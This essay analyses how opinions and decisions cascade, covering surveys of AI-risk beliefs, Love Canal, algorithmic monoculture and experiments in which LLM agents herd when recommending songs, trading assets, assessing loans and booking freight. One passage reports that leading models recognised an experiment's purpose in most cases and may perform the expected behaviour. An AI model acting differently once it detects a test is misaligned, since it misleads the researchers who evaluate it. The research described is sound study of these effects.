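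The survey can't show how much of the 13-year shift came from using the new systems and how much from hearing others' opinions of them. Timing would help separate the two. People who see the same evidence should change their estimates at about the same time, whereas copying spreads gradually, starting with those closest to the source. A better test would be to show a random half of respondents the previous survey's median before asking for their own estimates.

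Agreement on a number may even result from how the question is asked. In a public survey pointed out by a reader of the tournament report, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. Asking for a percentage seems to encourage answers between 1 and 99. The researchers who responded to Grace's survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and nobody knows how far their answer would fall if they had to give odds. Specialists with settled views should be less sensitive to wording than the public, but it may still affect them.

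### How a fear spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a loop in which public discussion makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads to more discussion. They call it an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two social processes drive the loop. People who know little accept the claim because others seem to believe it, and people who doubt it keep quiet or play along to win approval. As more doubters keep quiet, the discussion other people hear becomes more one-sided.

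The first process is looser than a strict information cascade, because repetition alone can strengthen a belief even if the listener learns nothing new. The second involves what Kuran calls preference falsification, which is publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. For example, an official might think a chemical spill is harmless but call for an expensive clean-up to avoid seeming callous.

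Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Local newspapers began to report residents' fears after the canal overflowed in 1976. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went from door to door, organised protests and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to pay for 239 families to move. People who questioned the danger risked being accused of joining a cover-up. A leaked study of chromosome damage, which scientists later rejected, put the story back on front pages in 1980, and President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up such sites.

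Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody proved a significant risk to the residents. Later research is mixed. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 6,181 people and could not show that their overall death rate differed from that of the state or county. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* says the follow-up research vindicates the sceptics. But Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, pointed out that the study relied on rough estimates of exposure and that many residents were still fairly young. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, found that children born there before the evacuation were more likely to be born prematurely.

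Fear of Love Canal could have spread through a cascade and still have been partly right. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that campaigns that spread beliefs this way often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of availability cascades include the American civil rights movement. If a belief spread by repetition, its popularity is weak evidence for it, but the other evidence for or against it is unaffected.

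### Manufactured alarm and suppressed concern

Some critics of AI safety say that its supporters have manufactured alarm. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI, called fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has come across in 20 years.

Parts of the AI debate fit the pattern of an information cascade. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers of such a statement see famous names but not the reasons behind them, so later signers could easily have relied on earlier ones. Company leaders may also benefit if a warning makes their product sound powerful. However, several prominent signers had explained their reasons at length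 elsewhere, so readers could check the arguments instead of counting the names. Optimism can spread the same way, through striking demonstrations and repeated forecasts of wealth, and Andreessen has a financial interest in its spread.

The opposite charge is that people inside AI companies are more worried than they admit. In 2024 it emerged that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymously, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Clearly some staff expected to be punished for speaking, but we can't infer how many others were silently worried and how many simply disagreed. Employees of AI safety organisations may feel the opposite pressure and hesitate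 to say that the danger looks small.

Opinion polls give some evidence of what people really believe about AI, because most respondents have little to lose by being honest. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. They answered in private, so fear of disapproval probably doesn't explain most of that worry, but they could still have picked it up from news coverage. In two Pew surveys from 2024, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts' optimism may reflect their greater knowledge of AI, but many of them also earn their living from it.

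To detect a gap between private and public views, researchers need a method that keeps each person's view hidden, such as the list experiment. Suppose half the employees of an AI company see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "My employer is moving too fast to be safe." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the employees agree with the added statement. If only 30% agree with it in a signed questionnaire, about 20% of employees are hiding their view.

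Varying who asks the questions would also be informative. Kuran and Sunstein cite research in which people answered questions about race differently depending on which race they thought the interviewer was. If employees sounded calm to a company interviewer and worried to one from a safety group, they would be adjusting to their audience, although that alone wouldn't show which answer was sincere. The same tests could be run at safety organisations, with the added statement reversed.

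### Many readers, few chatbots

Millions of people who ask a chatbot about AI may get the same answer. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can make a group's decisions worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgement.

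Their setting is hiring, and a simple case shows how the result arises. Two employers, picking in random order, each hire one person from a pool of three, only one of whom is outstanding. Each employer has its own panel, which ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time and last otherwise, independently of the other panel. An algorithm that both can buy ranks her first 85% of the time and last otherwise. If both employers use their panels, she is hired unless both panels are wrong, so the chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. If both use the algorithm, they follow the same ranking and both miss her when it is wrong, so the chance falls to 85%.

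Each employer would nevertheless choose the algorithm. If its rival uses a panel, an employer that switches to the algorithm raises its chance of hiring her from 45.5% to about 55%. If the rival already uses the algorithm, switching raises the chance from about 40% to 42.5%. Once both have switched, each has a 42.5% chance, lower than the 45.5% each had when both used panels.

A group's judgment can become less accurate in a similar way even when its members aren't competing. If five friends are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answers of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each friend is right more often than before, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 80%.

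Using different chatbots helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to tempting wrong options that would also fool people. But models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) repeatedly asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river".

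Chatbots also learn from people, which can turn a small bias into a larger one. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People chose sad 53% of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw that system's judgements became more likely to choose sad themselves, and often didn't realise how much it had influenced them. The effect was weaker when people interacted with other people, and an accurate AI system improved people's judgement. The AI was a small image classifier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to conversations with a chatbot.

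This feedback loop transmits a bias even if no one sets aside good evidence. A cascade becomes possible when AI systems read text that earlier ones wrote. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and three websites publish articles based on its answer. A second chatbot searches the web and finds those three articles and a page from the town archive with the right year. If it goes with the majority, three copies of one mistake outweigh the only independent evidence, and an article based on its answer adds a fourth copy.

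A hundred people who separately ask the first chatbot will also agree on the wrong year, but this is not a cascade, because none of them has seen the others' answers. Keeping the answers secret from one another would not change them, but one call to the town archive would.

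## Conformity and cascades among AI agents

AI systems can form a cascade when they act in turn and each sees what the earlier ones decided. Teams of LLM agents, which are large language models set up to make decisions or take actions, sometimes work this way. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, study agents with two parts. A language model reduces a text to one of a few labels, and a separate program combines that label with the earlier agents' decisions by Bayes' rule and picks the best action. They prove that if later agents see the decisions but not the labels, the agents always herd, meaning that after a finite number of turns they all take the same action.

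As in the two-choice model, this happens because one label can shift the odds only by a limited amount. In one example, agents take turns reading a social media user's posts and deciding whether the user spreads hate speech, and each label is right 80% of the time. Once the earlier decisions imply a probability above 80%, no single label can reverse the verdict. In one of the two runs that Jain and Krishnamurthy show, the agents settled on the wrong answer. If each agent could also see its predecessor's label, two contrary labels together could overturn any probability up to 94%, so herding would take longer to start. It would still happen eventually, because only a limited number of later agents would see each label.

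The proof applies to agents that use Bayes' rule exactly, but a language model may give too much or too little weight to other agents' decisions. Real agents can also pass on their reasons, which the 1992 models rule out. An agent that quotes the post it based its verdict on gives the next agent evidence, but a fluent argument can persuade without adding any. Only experiments can show which of these effects matters most.

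### The song experiment

The largest experiment so far copies Music Lab, a well-known study of people published in 2006. Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group could not see other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", each showing its own download counts, which started from zero. Songs that took an early lead attracted more downloads as a result, so a song's success became harder to predict and varied from one world to another.

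Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design for 168,480 agents built on 13 language models. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in one world did not see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw these counts, with the songs in random order ("weak influence"). In eight more worlds of the same size, agents saw the counts with the most recommended songs first ("strong influence").

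The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each world departed from independent judgement. It is zero when every song gets the same share of recommendations as it did without counts, and rises steeply as the shares move apart. If two songs would otherwise split the recommendations equally, a 60–40 split scores 0.02 and an 80–20 split scores 0.19.

On average, the language models diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and about four times as far under strong influence. The models differed greatly from one another. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far. In Gemma's worlds, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the other 690 almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998), while the songs' popularity in the independent world hardly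 predicted the outcome (0.118). Among people under weak influence, independent popularity predicted the outcome better than the first 30 choices did (0.74 against 0.32).

People also corrected their early mistakes more reliably. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the independent ranking better than the first half did. Some LLM worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved away. Under strong influence, their average change was near zero. A longer run might still have corrected the LLM worlds.

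More capable models were less susceptible. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. This correlation was weaker under weak influence. Even the less susceptible models didn't reliably correct themselves.

The comparison with people is loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People heard the music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded their favourites, whereas agents read the lyrics of exactly four songs and made recommendations. Nobody has run the agents' version of the experiment on people. People also favour the top of a list more than most of the models do, which could account for some of the human herding under strong influence and so hide part of the gap between people and agents. Each LLM world contained copies of a single model, and the agents had no incentive to be accurate.

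The results also do not establish an information cascade in the strict sense. An agent can recommend only songs whose lyrics it has read, and the counts influence which four it reads. A song may therefore fail because no agent opened it, even if every agent would have liked it. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the reading limit explains part of the herding but probably not all of it.

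### Traders that overlooked the crowd

A trading experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In 2009, Cipriani and Guarino studied 32 finance professionals in London, who traded in groups of eight. The asset they traded was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader's private signal about its value was right 70% of the time. Before learning their signal, traders had to state what they would do if it was good and if it was bad. Anyone who planned to buy in both cases was ignoring their own signal.

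In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the professionals. In the first version, the price adjusted fully after every trade, so following one's own signal was always best, as Avery and Zemsky's theory predicts. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, traders knew that important news had arrived but the price-setter did not, so the price moved slowly and copying other traders could be profitable. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

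The models never herded in either version. In the first, they sometimes ignored their signal, but when they did, they always traded against the crowd. The professionals also went against the crowd more often than they followed it, so the gap in herding is smaller than these percentages suggest.

The models' written explanations show that they weren't reasoning especially well. In nearly two-thirds of them, the model valued the asset using only its own signal, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because that was below 30, even though a run of sales had driven the price down. Ignoring other traders reduced the agents' earnings in the second version, where they earned an average of 3.8 lire (the experiment's currency), compared with 15 for agents that Hansen and Lee told when copying was the best choice.

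Asking the models to act as profit-maximising professionals changed little. In the second version, they began to herd when the prompt stated outright that herding was optimal. Even then, they herded in only 47% of decisions, though herding was optimal in 82%.

Agents followed the crowd when choosing songs but not when trading, and the form of their private evidence is a more likely explanation than prices. A rising price makes copying less attractive, but Hansen and Lee also tested a fixed price of 50, a setup much like the two-choice model, and agents still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions. Each trader's signal had a stated accuracy that translated directly into a value of 70 or 30. A song title reveals little about the lyrics, so the count beside it may be the most useful information available. Agents could also read the count directly, whereas they had to work out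 what past trades implied.

The way information is presented can affect these models' decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. To find out what produces herding, researchers could change one feature at a time, for example by replacing the coloured signals with vague written reports or by showing a running count of purchases.

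### When agents explain themselves

The agents in both experiments saw one another's choices but not the reasons for them. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) let agents read one another's reasons. Four agents, acting as a regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, took turns assessing 5,760 invented loan applications. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written.

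Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of earlier errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more prone to cascades. This conclusion conflicts with the song experiment.

Both findings may be right. The large models in the loan experiment were Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, neither of which is a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length. In the song experiment, reasoning models herded least. Larger models may also write more persuasive explanations, which would increase conformity only when agents can read them.

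High agreement is weak evidence of influence, because all four agents ran on the same model and read the same application, so they might have agreed without seeing one another's answers. The effect of speaking order is stronger evidence. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did, and they varied by at least 14 percentage points across orderings even for the large models. The variation disappeared when the agents answered separately. The first agent evidently influenced the rest, but since they all had the same facts, its decision revealed no hidden evidence and the others were adopting its interpretation.

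Conversation doesn't always increase conformity. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, includes a new version of an earlier herding experiment. In the original, an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had supposedly picked each option. In the new version, it had to work out the others' views from a round-table discussion. Herding was weaker in the new version and disappeared in some set-ups. The odds of an agent changing its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original.

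The audit also found that leading models could identify the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65% of cases. A model that recognises a conformity test may reproduce the human behaviour described in textbooks, which is a serious problem for studies that use LLMs to learn about human society. It matters less for predicting how agents will behave at work, because a company whose software shows agents a vote count needs to measure how they respond to vote counts. The loan agents conformed while reading full explanations, so conversation does not reliably prevent conformity.

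### Agreement without copying

Agents can also make the same choice before they have anything to copy. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents each book a truck every day for 30 days, choosing among 20 carriers. On the first day, when no agent had seen another's choice, 34 to 38 of the 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT picked the same carrier. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also chose that carrier more often than any other.

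Ezaki and colleagues describe this as a cascade that is complete at the start. But no agent had inferred anything from another's choice, so the pattern is closer to algorithmic monoculture. Part of the agreement may have been sensible, because a fixed formula that scored every carrier in the same way also concentrated demand strongly, as it would if a few carriers offered the best combination of price and reliability.

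The agents' choices then became less concentrated, because the favourite carrier ran out of trucks and raised its price. Some agents turned to cheap newcomers with no customer ratings. Nothing in the song experiment pushed agents towards less popular choices, since they could recommend a popular song as easily as an unpopular one.

Sharing a model doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had LLM agents decide whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund. When the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, the best decision depended on what the other investors would do. Agents with identical instructions formed different beliefs about this, and only some withdrew. They became more consistent when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's health. A company that wants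 to know whether its agents will act alike therefore has to test them on the specific task, first separately and then together.

### Two precedents from the markets

Automated trading systems were making similar trades long before language models began to trade. From 7 to 9 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, lost heavily while the wider stock market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds had bought and raised the prices of those they had bet against, and as their losses grew, those funds had to sell too. Khandani and Lo inferred this from the simulated returns of a typical strategy, because they couldn't see the funds' actual trades. If they are right, the losses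 could spread through forced selling among funds with similar strategies without any fund copying another's trades, although the funds may have learned those strategies from one another in earlier years.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the fall within half an hour. Automatic rules played a large part, although Hansen and Lee list the event among examples of human irrationality. According to the official US investigation, an investment company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures (contracts tied to the future level of a share index). The program set its pace by recent trading volume and did not adjust for price. High-speed trading firms passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Other automated traders stopped trading as prices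 swung, leaving fewer buyers. US authorities later said a London trader's fake orders had also contributed.

The investment company wasn't forced to sell, and its program didn't treat other people's trades as evidence of what the shares were worth. But many firms used similar rules for pausing in a turbulent market, so buyers disappeared at the same time. Neither event was an information cascade, and preventing traders from seeing one another's decisions would not have removed the main cause of either.

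### Remedies for groups of agents

The most direct remedy for copying is to collect every agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. In the loan experiment this eliminated the effect of speaking order, but another agent then had to combine the four opinions. When that judge was a small model, it approved about 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. When the judge was Llama 3.1 70B, it approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones. The experiment didn't test a simple majority vote, which needs no judge.

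Hiding vote counts also reduces copying. In the song experiment, groups of agents that saw no counts made almost identical choices overall. If agents must see the counts, listing the options in random order helps, since listing the most popular first raised average divergence by about 65%. Reducing the randomness in the models' answers didn't help.

Hiding other agents' choices can also hide correct answers. Making individual models resist pressure involves the same trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo, cited by Hashemi and colleagues, tested 23 models and found that methods that helped a model resist mistaken peers generally made it less willing to learn from correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on difficult science questions and factual recall.

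Jain and Krishnamurthy propose that agents share their private labels until the evidence passes a chosen threshold, and only then start following the crowd. This delays herding and makes the final decision more accurate, but sharing costs money and may expose private data, so the best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

Mixing models from different companies to add variety had no clear effect in the freight market, which is unsurprising given that GPT, Claude and Gemini all tended to favour the same carrier. Neither shuffling the list of carriers nor showing how popular each one was made a clear difference. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, so a mixture might still help when the problem is agents copying each other.

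Showing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day did work as a remedy in the freight market. It reduced the concentration of demand by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, a measure of how much they gained from the market. The agents could keep the same preferences and still avoid carriers that were already full.
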